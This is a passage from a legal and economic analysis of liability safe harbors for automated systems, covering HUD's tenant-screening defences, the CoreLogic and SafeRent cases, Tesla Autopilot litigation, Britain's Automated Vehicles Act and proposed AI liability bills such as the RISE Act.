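HUD's explanation and its draft text also set different standards for which inputs would defeat the defence. The explanation said a claimant could answer the defence by showing that a factor was correlated with a protected class. Credit history would fail that test because credit scores differ by race. Cohen Milstein cites median scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. The draft text excluded only "substitutes or close proxies" for a protected class, a test that credit history might well pass. The draft text would therefore have protected most landlords who use credit data, while the explanation's standard would have made the defence nearly useless to them.

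### Why the third-party defence favors standard products

Of the three defences, only the third-party defence did not require the model to predict anything. Suppose a landlord receives 300 applications a year and can buy either the standard score or a fairer one from a new company. The landlord can also pay $2,000 to test the standard score and correct its worst problems. The figures are invented, and expected liability is the average yearly cost of discrimination claims.

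| Option | Yearly price, including any testing | Expected liability without the defence | Total without the defence | Total with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard score, untested | $6,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Standard score, tested | $8,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |
| Fairer score from a new company | $6,500 | $1,000 | $7,500 | $7,500 |

Without the defence, the landlord buys the fairer score. The defence makes the untested standard score the cheapest option, because the new company doesn't set industry standards and so its customers get no protection. Testing the standard score would cost $2,000 and no longer save the landlord any money.

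Testing could even make a landlord worse off. A landlord who asked the screening company to take account of vouchers, or to ignore old criminal charges, would arguably be choosing the model's inputs and could lose the defence. If the test showed that the score rejected far more Black applicants and the landlord kept using it, a claimant might cite that as evidence of intentional discrimination, which the defence didn't cover.

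HUD compared this defence to one for defendants whose choices are limited by law. The comparison is weak, because a landlord has to obey a statute but can choose which score to buy, or buy none. HUD argued more persuasively that a landlord may not know what is inside a purchased model, so the maker is the proper party to sue. Economic theory partly supports this, since holding the maker liable can work well when its customers can't judge the product. But the proposal only protected the landlord, and assumed that a claim against the maker was available instead of creating one.

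In 2019 it was uncertain whether a vendor could be liable for its tenant screening product. The AI Now Institute (2019), a research group that commented on the proposal, cited an early ruling that CoreLogic could be liable for its product. CoreLogic later won the case.

The privacy group EPIC (2019) supported publishing the models, including their factors and weights. This would address a reason HUD gave for protecting landlords, which was that they may not know how the models work. Screening companies would presumably resist disclosing their methods to competitors, but a rule could instead require them to show the models to customers and claimants in confidence.

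The validation defence had a better claim to being a real safe harbor, because it would have required an expert to examine whether the model worked. It would also have suited small landlords. A landlord who receives 30 applications a year can't tell a biased score from bad luck, but a reviewer can use data from thousands of buildings. However, the draft did not specify who should pay the reviewer, how often to repeat the review, or whether it had to cover applicants like the landlord's own. A screening company could therefore have commissioned one study and given it to every customer, including those whose applicants were very different from the people studied.

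The proposal's defenders could fairly say that the existing law discouraged some useful automation, because a score is easier to challenge than a landlord's personal impressions. The inputs and validation defences would at least have required a model that predicts something, though not one that predicts better than the landlord. The third-party defence would have protected a landlord who replaced careful personal decisions with a standard score that performed worse.

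### What became of the rule

The proposal drew more than 45,000 comments. HUD's final rule of September 2020 dropped all three defences but added a different one for policies that predict an outcome, such as unpaid rent. The defendant had to show that the prediction served a valid interest and that the predicted outcome did not have a disparate impact. One way to do this was to compare outcomes between groups of accepted applicants. If 8% of Black tenants and 8% of white tenants fall behind on rent, the landlord has some evidence of having applied the same standard to both groups. If the rate is 4% for Black tenants and 8% for white tenants, Black applicants probably had to meet a higher standard to be accepted.

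Such averages can mislead because they include many tenants who were never close to rejection. Still, a landlord using this defence would have had to look at results. A claimant could have defeated it by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that achieved the same outcome without materially greater costs.

This version never took effect either. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked it on October 25, 2020, and HUD (2023) formally restored the 2013 test. Since the 2013 test remained in force throughout, researchers cannot compare periods with and without the defence.

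In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. Blackwell and Springer (2025) report in *HUD Sends Disparate Impact Rule Changes to OMB* that HUD sent a final rule to the White House for review that August. In January 2026, however, HUD published a proposal to remove its disparate impact regulations, with 30 days for comment. It does not appear to have issued a final version. In September 2026, Smith (2026) still described the administration as moving to eliminate the standard, in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

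Removing the regulations would not itself create a shield, because disparate impact claims rest on the Act as the Supreme Court interprets it. HUD says the change would not affect anyone's rights or obligations. In a law firm's note, *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, Kelly (2026) advises housing providers to keep assessing their policies for discriminatory effects. Unlike the 2019 defences, repeal would give a landlord's algorithm no more protection than a written rule, so it would give landlords no special reason to automate.

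Landlords could still become less careful if they expected fewer lawsuits. HUD has said it will prioritize claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. But Smith reports that 14 state attorneys general have promised to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in housing. A landlord's exposure may therefore vary more by state.

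The change for lenders is larger. In April 2026 the CFPB finalized a rule ending the use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers all kinds of loans, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The rule was due to take effect in July.

Researchers may be able to study this change because home loans are still subject to disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which does not cover car loans. They could compare how carefully lenders test their scoring models for each kind of loan before and after the change. The comparison would be imperfect, since a bank may use the same testing team for both and may doubt that the new rule will last. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organizations challenged the rule in court in October.

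### Landlord or screening company

Two lawsuits show how courts have divided responsibility without any special defence. Both rulings came in July 2023, within a week of each other. A Connecticut judge ruled for CoreLogic on the housing discrimination claims over CrimSAFE, and a Massachusetts judge refused to dismiss the claims against SafeRent, the same screening business under a new name.

| | CrimSAFE | SafeRent Score |
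|---|---|---|
| What the landlord receives | Criminal records that match its own filters | A score it can't adjust |
| Result for the screening company | Won at trial and on appeal | Settled for $2.275 million |
| Result for the landlord | Settled separately and accepted the applicant | Judge let the claims proceed; not a party to SafeRent's settlement |
| Would the third-party defence have protected the landlord? | Probably not, because it chose the filters | Probably, if SafeRent counted as a "recognized third party" |

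CoreLogic won because the landlord, WinnResidential, had chosen the filters and made the decision. WinnResidential turned down Arroyo's son, then let him move in about 14 months later, ten days after a hearing on Arroyo's complaint to a state commission.

By default, CoreLogic gave new users the full records and told them to verify that the records applied to the applicant. These defaults also helped its case in court, even though WinnResidential's leasing agent had ignored the instruction. A screening company has good reason to include such an instruction whether or not it expects users to read it.

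The Second Circuit left open the possibility of claims against screening companies whose customers exercise no judgment. In employment law, an employer can be liable for firing someone because of a biased supervisor's report, even if the manager who made the final decision was unbiased. The court refused to apply this theory to CoreLogic because WinnResidential had set its own policies. The outcome might be different if a landlord always followed a fixed score.

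HUD's proposal placed responsibility on the maker of a standard model, while the Second Circuit placed it on the landlord. These views are compatible if whoever chooses the criteria is responsible for them, so that WinnResidential answers for its filters and SafeRent for its score. Tenants would have nobody to sue only if a rule like HUD's protected the landlord and a court also held that the maker of a fixed score was protected merely because the landlord made the final decision.

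The ruling also made such cases harder to bring. The Connecticut Fair Housing Center had sued alongside Arroyo on behalf of Black applicants, but the Second Circuit held that an organization can't sue merely because it spent money opposing a company's practices. Arroyo's own claim concerned Hispanic applicants, so no plaintiff remained to pursue the claim about Black applicants. Proving a disparate impact requires statistics, and in this case it also took a ten-day trial. Few rejected tenants can pay for that on their own, and a screening company that expects fewer organizations to sue has less reason to test its product.

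In the SafeRent case, the decision was delegated much more completely. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a voucher, applied for an apartment in Massachusetts in 2021, and the management company rejected her because of her score. Fortune reports that she sent references showing she had paid rent on time for 16 years, and that the company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. Cohen Milstein says the judge found it plausible that landlords had relied solely on the score. The judge let the Fair Housing Act claims proceed against both SafeRent and the landlord, Metropolitan Management Group.

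The settlement received final approval in November 2024. The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) states that the settlement is not an admission of liability, so it does not establish that SafeRent broke the law. The settlement covered two groups of voucher holders who lost housing in Massachusetts because of their scores. The first included applicants of any race, and the second only Black and Hispanic applicants. The first group sued over income discrimination, which Massachusetts law bans but the federal Act does not. Tenants in a state without such a law would have a narrower case.

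SafeRent also agreed to change its product. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that for five years SafeRent must omit scores, and any advice to accept or decline based on them, from the reports the settlement covers. Customers requesting a score must certify that the applicant does not currently have a publicly funded voucher. A careless landlord could certify this without asking, but SafeRent can no longer sell the score as suitable for every applicant.

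A third party that the claimants accept must validate any new screening score SafeRent develops, according to Fortune. HUD's validation defence also relied on an outside expert, but it would have let the landlord or screening company choose the expert. A rejected tenant who distrusted the expert would have had to prove in court that the expert was biased or the analysis inadequate.

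## Driver assistance: who answers for a crash

Courts dividing blame between a landlord and a screening company ask who made the decision. When a car steers itself, the answer depends on whether the law still expects a person to watch the road. A person using driver assistance must watch the road and is held responsible for most crashes, but when an automated system does the driving, there may be no driver to blame.

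### Assistance and automation

SAE International, an engineering body formerly called the Society of Automotive Engineers, grades driving systems from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed, but not both | Drive |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watch the road and step in without being asked |
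| 3 | Drives itself in limited conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in limited conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing, in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives itself anywhere | Nothing |

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 is the important one for liability. A system's level depends partly on what the maker says the driver must do, so two cars with similar cameras and software can be classified differently. A maker can improve a Level 2 system until it rarely needs help and still leave the driver responsible.

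The driver's agreement to keep watch partly shields the maker from liability, although no statute created this shield. The maker can still be liable for a defective design or inadequate warnings. But it can argue that the driver didn't keep watch as agreed, and a jury that accepts this will put most or all of the fault on the driver.

Madeleine Clare Elish described the danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a person takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely control, which protects the system's reputation and its maker. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had seldom practised. The Norwegian participants who blamed a car's owner more when the car had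 an unused manual mode reacted much as Elish would expect.

A driver who can brake at any moment has more control than this description suggests. But people watch less closely as the system handles more, as the economic model of inattentive users predicts, so they may not use that control.

### The crash in Key Largo

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, partly to help with a 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo in Florida. The car had Autopilot, a Level 2 system that keeps it in its lane and at a set speed. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

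On April 25, 2019, McGee was using Autopilot on Card Sound Road, an unlit, two-lane rural road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

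McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at that speed. The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it didn't brake or sound an alarm. About a minute earlier, the dashboard had shown a message that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact and showed another visual alert, but McGee was looking at the floor.

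McGee testified that he knew Autopilot didn't make the car self-driving, and that stopping at signs was his job. But he also thought the car would stop for a parked one. People can hold both beliefs, and expecting the car to stop makes it feel less dangerous to neglect their own responsibility for driving.

His record also suggests that the warnings had stopped working on him. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts", which shut off Autopilot after repeated inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he had already received one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

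### Three missing features

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla and settled separately with McGee. The plaintiffs did not deny that McGee had been careless, but argued that Tesla should have expected carelessness and designed for it. Tesla (2025) answered each of their design complaints in a motion asking the judge to overturn the verdict.

| Missing feature | Argument against Tesla | Tesla's answer |
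|---|---|---|
| Limits on where Autopilot works | The manual said to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on Card Sound Road | Of more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only the Cadillac CT6 had such limits, and it was designed for hands-free driving |
| A camera that monitors the driver | Sensing force on the steering wheel doesn't establish that anyone is looking at the road | Only four cars had such cameras, and McGee's hand was on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds |
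| Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane | The car detected the Tahoe and did nothing | No car in 2019 could do this, and braking for false alarms could cause other crashes |

Tesla's answer about the camera arguably helps the other side. If McGee was holding the wheel while looking at the floor, the sensor was measuring the wrong thing. A camera might have detected within a second or two that he had looked away, though an alert might not have made him look up in time.

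Tesla has a stronger argument about braking. The system that detected the Tahoe was collecting data for future features and couldn't operate the brakes. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, and a car that overrules its driver can cause crashes as well as prevent them, because drivers sometimes need to accelerate out of danger. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports a similar, later crash in Texas, in which the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down before the car hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The claimants' own experts conceded that limits on where Autopilot works would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. Such limits might still have made him less willing to look away.

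Tesla had some warning about the other two features. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't impose rules, recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention. Tesla did not respond to the NTSB. It says the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), later rejected the recommendations.

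The claimants also argued that Tesla's marketing gave drivers a false impression of what Autopilot could do, according to WSHB, a law firm that writes from the defence side. A Tesla commercial had said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's claims, although he had probably watched online videos about the car, including one of people driving it hands-free. A survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself, which is a small share but a large number of drivers when a company sells millions of cars.

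### What the jury decided

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It assigned the other 67% to McGee, as Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes in a brief supporting Tesla. Before the trial, Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026).

| Damages | Jury's total | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Benavides's side | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
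| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| **Total** | **About $329 million** | **About $243 million** |

McGee's share of the fault reduced Tesla's compensatory damages by about $86 million, a partial shield even in a case Tesla lost. A driver's fault can also shield the maker completely. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier suit by the driver's side over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking. The jury put no blame on Tesla. Benavides and Angulo, however, were bystanders who had done nothing wrong, and jurors may be less willing to let a driver's carelessness defeat a bystander's claim.

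The punitive damages are the most vulnerable part of the verdict. Florida normally limits them to three times the compensatory damages. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, compared the $200 million punitive award with the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which puts it well within the limit. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups, argues that only Tesla's own $42.57 million share should count. That would limit punitive damages to $127.7 million, and Tesla would owe a total of about $170 million. The brief also argues that the Constitution may cap punitive damages at the amount of compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

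They would prefer no punitive damages. Florida allows them only for conduct comparable to manslaughter. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a state appeals court refused to allow a punitive claim over another Autopilot crash, partly because the system met industry standards.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August, and there appears to have been no decision since.

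A Florida senator also proposed a law to shield companies like Tesla. Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of makers of advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, though legislators could revive it.

### Would such verdicts make cars less safe?

Tesla argues that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Any safety feature may embolden a few people while protecting many more. If carmakers must pay whenever a reckless driver misuses a feature, they may stop offering it. Fortune (2025) reports that other carmakers working on self-driving features also fear massive liability, even when the driver was reckless.

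According to the Chamber's brief, the claimants argued that this car needed limits on where it could be used, a driver-facing camera and wider automatic braking because it had Autopilot, not that every car needed them. Tesla could therefore have reduced its exposure to liability by leaving Autopilot out, an effect the brief calls an "innovation tax". The brief also warns that jurors in 2025 may have judged a 2019 car by what had since become normal.

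The claimants' lawyer, Adam Boumel, replied that Tesla had put Autopilot on the road "before it was ready and before it was safe". On this view, liability should delay a product until its maker has added the safeguards it needs. A maker would face liability for selling the feature without those safeguards, and could avoid much of that liability by adding them.

Which side is right depends on which features makers would drop. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, has found that automatic emergency braking with collision warnings cuts front-to-rear crashes by about half. Fewer cars with automatic braking would mean more deaths. But in 2024 IIHS reported little evidence that systems combining steering and speed control prevent crashes, and described them as a convenience. If makers sold fewer of those systems, or sold them with stricter monitoring,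 safety might not suffer.

The verdict does not separate the two kinds of feature well. The claimants argued, among other things, that Tesla's automatic braking covered too few hazards, and a company that fears being sued for imperfect braking has some reason to offer less of it. Jurors considered several theories together, so other makers probably can't tell which missing feature led them to find against Tesla. A ruling that faulted only the monitoring or the lack of limits on where Autopilot works would give makers clearer guidance.

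Making firms that lose in court pay more than the harm they caused is one way to correct for victims who never collect. In the worked example about reviewing applications, firms took too little care when few victims sued successfully. The $243 million award against Tesla is about 1.9 times the $129 million of harm the jury found. By a simple calculation, an award of that size would give a maker the right incentive if it escaped paying in slightly under half of all similar crashes. Nobody knows how often makers escape paying, partly because some settlements are confidential. In September 2026, for instance, Tesla confidentially settled a case over a Model S that hit a parked fire truck with Autopilot on, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

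Victims also need evidence, which the maker often holds. In the Key Largo case, Tesla told the claimants that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher managed to retrieve it. Judge Bloom imposed sanctions on the company in October 2025 over "willful" and "deliberate" violations, Electrek reports. Without that data, the jury would have had less evidence. Under ordinary liability, then, makers may be held responsible less often than their share of the fault would justify.

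### Prosecuting the person at the wheel

Drivers can also face criminal charges. On December 29, 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when it left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people inside. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter, apparently the first felony charges in the United States against someone using a widely sold driver-assistance system. He pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023.

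A Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors had detected Riad's hand on the wheel. The crash data indicated that nobody had touched the brakes in the six minutes before the impact. As with McGee, the car's attention test was meant to ensure that the driver supervised the car, but a driver could pass it without doing so.

Rafaela Vasquez was the paid safety operator in a self-driving Uber test car. In March 2018, the car killed Elaine Herzberg as Herzberg pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show, and the NTSB concluded that she had been looking at the phone instead of the road.

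The NTSB also found serious faults in Uber's system and supervision. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving. It had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and did too little to check that the remaining operator was watching.

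In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A year later prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

This comes close to Elish's description, because the law punished the person nearest the failure rather than the company that had created much of the risk. But Vasquez's only important task was to watch the road, and doing so might well have saved Herzberg. A fair rule could hold both the operator and the company responsible. Charging only the operator is a problem because Uber was the party that could have put a second person in every car.

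Uber did that after the crash and also began monitoring its operators' attention in real time. Prosecutors didn't charge Vasquez until more than two years after the crash, so her prosecution can't have prompted these changes. Uber had other reasons to make them, including bad publicity, a quick settlement with Herzberg's family and the loss of permission to test in Arizona.

### Does punishment keep drivers attentive?

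No study seems to have measured whether drivers pay more attention after a prosecution or a large verdict. But drivers using Level 2 systems already risk civil liability, prison and death if they crash. If they still look away, the threat of slightly more punishment is unlikely to change their behavior much.

IIHS and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 20 Massachusetts drivers for about a month. Half of them drove a Volvo that could both steer and control its speed. By the end, drivers using that system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving without it. The sample is small, but careless people buying these cars can't easily explain the change over time, because the researchers followed the same drivers.

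In a later study, IIHS recorded 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot. They received 3,858 reminders to pay attention, or about one every three miles. Most reminders ended within about three seconds. The number that escalated fell by 64% after the first week, but the drivers also did more unrelated things around the time of each reminder as they got used to the system. They seem to have learned to answer the reminders and return to what they were doing, which is a form of nominal review.

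In 2022, the drivers' association AAA found that systems monitoring drivers with cameras alerted distracted drivers about 50 seconds sooner, on average, than those that sensed the steering wheel. At 62 mph, a car covers almost a mile in that time. When IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 driver-assistance systems in 2024, it gave 11 of them, including Tesla's, its lowest grade. The manufacturers all sold cars under much the same liability rules, which had evidently not been enough to produce good monitoring across the industry.

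The regulator NHTSA has had some effect. It investigated hundreds of Autopilot crashes and found that the system's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention". In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars for a software update that made the warnings more prominent and could suspend drivers from using Autopilot if they repeatedly ignored them. Mary Cummings, an expert for the claimants in the Key Largo case, thought the update would probably have kept McGee from using Autopilot that day. That seems plausible, since he had 23 strikeouts in three months.

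It is unclear how well the recall worked. NHTSA opened a second investigation after 20 further crashes involving updated cars. Some crashes would happen even with an excellent system, so a proper comparison would need the crash rate per mile before and after the recall, for similar roads and drivers. Tesla still let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for.

The $243 million verdict does not seem to have made Tesla much more cautious about driver attention, either. In December 2025, four months after the verdict, the company was loosening its restrictions on texting while its more advanced Full Self-Driving system was on, although drivers were still responsible for supervising it. In *Is texting behind the wheel of a self-driving Tesla crazy?*, Sherman (2025) quotes a safety campaigner who complained that this amounted to letting drivers break the law. Tesla may expect to win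 its appeal, or it may consider the risk small because the new system is good enough.

### Britain's alternative

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 legally distinguishes driver assistance from automation and shifts responsibility when a car qualifies as automated. The government can authorise a vehicle as automated only if it can drive legally, and at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver, without anyone monitoring it.

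Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how it drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. They are still responsible for things like insurance and must stay fit to drive. If the system signals them to take over, they get time to respond, after which they can become liable again. The car must also be able to deal with the situation safely if they don't take over.

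| | Level 2 car in Florida | Authorised self-driving car in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who must watch the road | The driver | Nobody, until the system asks the user to take over |
| Who answers for a traffic offence | The driver | The authorised company, through regulatory penalties |
| Who compensates an injured bystander | The driver, and the maker if the claimant proves a defect | The car's insurer, which may recover the money from the maker |
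| What happens if the system performs badly | Lawsuits and possible recalls | The government can also fine the company or withdraw authorisation |

Compensation comes from an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. An injured person claims from the insurer without proving that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer can then pursue the maker, but only if the maker would have been liable to the victim. Benavides's family and Angulo waited more than six years for a verdict. An insurer can wait that long, handles many similar claims and may know what data to ask for, so makers will probably escape liability less often.

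Suppose that wider automatic braking would cost $60 per car and prevent $100 of crash damage (invented figures). A maker that expects to pay for all the damage would fit it, but one that expects to pay a third, like the Florida maker, would leave it out because fitting it would save only $33 in damages. In theory the Florida maker could still sell the feature, because a driver liable for the rest should be willing to pay up to $67 for it. But a driver who already believes the car will stop for parked vehicles won't see a reason to buy it.

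The British immunity removes the user's legal reason to watch the road. This makes sense because the law no longer relies on the user to catch mistakes, though it would be reckless in a Level 2 car. It matches responsibility to ability better than asking people to supervise a machine that rarely needs intervention. The weak point is the handover, because a user who has been reading for an hour may take over badly, and the Act can hold them responsible soon afterwards.

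The Act also lets a company avoid answering for its car's driving by selling a nearly identical system, without authorisation, as driver assistance. The driver is then liable. Parliament made this less attractive by banning marketing that is likely to make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself. A name like "Autopilot" might be risky under that rule. But the ban can't stop buyers from learning through experience that a car rarely makes mistakes.

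It is too early to know how well any of this works. In June 2025 the government said it would bring forward pilots of self-driving taxi and bus services to spring 2026 and put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027, so drivers can't yet rely on the immunity.

Some carmakers have promised to accept responsibility without waiting for a law. Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever its cars were driving themselves, though it sold no such car then. Mercedes-Benz made a more concrete commitment in 2022, saying it would take responsibility if Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, caused a crash while driving. The driver still had to take over when asked.

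Mercedes restricted Drive Pilot to slow traffic on suitable highways, and the system would not engage anywhere else. Tesla said almost nobody in the industry used limits like these for driver assistance in 2019. Regulators also required some of these limits, so the promise of liability doesn't fully explain them. But a company that pays for its system's crashes has a clear reason to decide where the system is safe to use, instead of leaving that decision to a driver like McGee.

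## Safe harbors written for AI since 2025

Since 2025, legislators have been considering laws that would let AI companies avoid paying for some harms if they meet certain conditions, whereas Mercedes volunteered to take responsibility for its system's driving. Most of these measures are still bills or proposals. The laws that states have passed mainly limit state penalties rather than private lawsuits.

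The two most detailed designs protect developers. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, covers developers of systems used by licensed professionals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers of the most advanced systems from claims over their customers' misuse, if a private regulator certifies the developers.

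| Scheme | Who gets protection | From what | In return for | What ends it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (federal) | Developers of AI that professionals use | Civil claims over the AI's errors | Publishing technical documents and known failure modes | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, or a late update that causes harm | Bill |
| Ball's proposal | Certified developers of advanced AI | Tort claims over misuse by others | Meeting a private regulator's standards | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence or loss of certification | Proposal |
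| California SB 813, early version | Certified developers | Injury and property damage claims | Certification by a body the state has approved | Loss of certification | Did not pass in 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers of the largest models | Claims over disasters, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Publishing safety and transparency reports | Intent or recklessness | Introduced in 2026 |
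| Texas HB 149 | Developers and deployers | State penalties under that law | Finding a violation through testing, feedback or internal review | Not specified | Took effect in January 2026 |
| Utah's 2024 AI law | Companies in approved pilots | Some state rules and fines | Safeguards agreed with the state | Breach or expiry of the agreement | In use |
| Colorado SB 24-205, as passed in 2024 | Developers and deployers of AI for important decisions | State claims of carelessness, through a rebuttable presumption | Impact assessments and other listed duties | Proof of carelessness | Postponed in 2025 to June 2026, to allow time for a rewrite |

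Texas and Colorado both wrote defences for companies that look for problems. The Texas law mainly bans developing or using AI with a harmful intent, such as an intent to discriminate, and only the attorney general can enforce it. As worded, its defence requires a company to discover a violation but not to fix it, while the 2024 version of Colorado's law required both. Texas separately gives companies 60 days to fix a problem after a warning.

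The Texas defense may change behavior less than it seems to, because a company that has never measured whom its software rejects is hard to accuse of intending to discriminate. Such a company has little to fear from this law even if it never tests its software.

To qualify for Colorado's presumption, a landlord using a tenant score would have had to manage the system's risks, assess its effects every year and offer rejected applicants an appeal, with human review where feasible. HUD's third-party defence required none of this. But Colorado's presumption would have given the landlord little extra protection, because the attorney general would normally have to prove carelessness anyway.

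### Who would check under the RISE Act

Suppose a hospital doctor uses an AI system that recommends drug doses. Under the RISE Act, the system's developer must publish a "model card" covering its training data, test methods, performance, intended uses and limits. The developer must also publish the instructions that shape the system's behavior, including hidden prompts and the guidance it gave to people who rated the system's answers during training. It can redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if it explains each omission in writing.

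In return, a patient harmed by a wrong dose can't sue the developer for the error. The bill defines an error to include misleading output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". This definition covers most negligence claims, so the shield removes a patient's main ground for suing. Read literally, the bill would also stop a hospital that has paid the patient from recovering its losses from the developer.

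The doctor remains liable. According to *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), professionals keep the duty to verify the system's outputs. That gives the doctor a reason to check them, and the published documents make checking easier. De Chiara and colleagues' model supports this division of responsibility while a technology is immature, especially if buyers can see how accurate a system is.

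How much a model card would reveal depends on the industry, because it only has to be as rigorous as those of the developer's peers. If every developer publishes vague test results, vague results are enough. The doctor's incentive may also be weaker than the bill assumes. In experiments by Tobia and colleagues, participants judged doctors most favorably when they accepted an AI's recommendation of standard care, and the bill doesn't change how jurors judge a doctor who rejects such a recommendation.

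The developer has reasons both to test and to avoid testing. Hospitals that carry all the liability would probably pay more for a system with good published results. But the developer only has to disclose limitations it knows about, so testing may give it more to disclose. Deliberately avoiding tests that would reveal a dangerous flaw might count as recklessness, though a patient would have to prove it.

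The update rule also lets a developer keep its immunity in some cases when its documents are out of date. If the developer learns on March 1 that the system misreads some kidney tests, it has until March 31 to update its documents. It keeps its immunity for a wrong dose given to a patient on March 20, unless it was reckless. If it still hasn't updated the documents by April 10 and another patient is harmed, that patient must show that the missing update caused the harm. A doctor who never reads the documents would have made the same mistake with an updated version, so the developer could remain immune.

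The bill's definition of a professional as someone who "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools" could have the opposite effect. A patient might argue that a doctor who approved every recommendation exercised no judgment, and that the developer therefore has no immunity. If courts agreed, developers would have a reason to discourage nominal review. But the clause is more naturally read as describing the profession than the doctor's conduct on a particular day.

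The liability shield in the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025 would not cover most automated housing decisions, because a landlord is not normally a licensed professional serving a client. People who take advice directly from a chatbot could still sue its developer. AIP's page on the bill lists no co-sponsors and no action after its introduction in June 2025. The bill's start date, December 1, 2025, has passed.

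### Ball's private regulators

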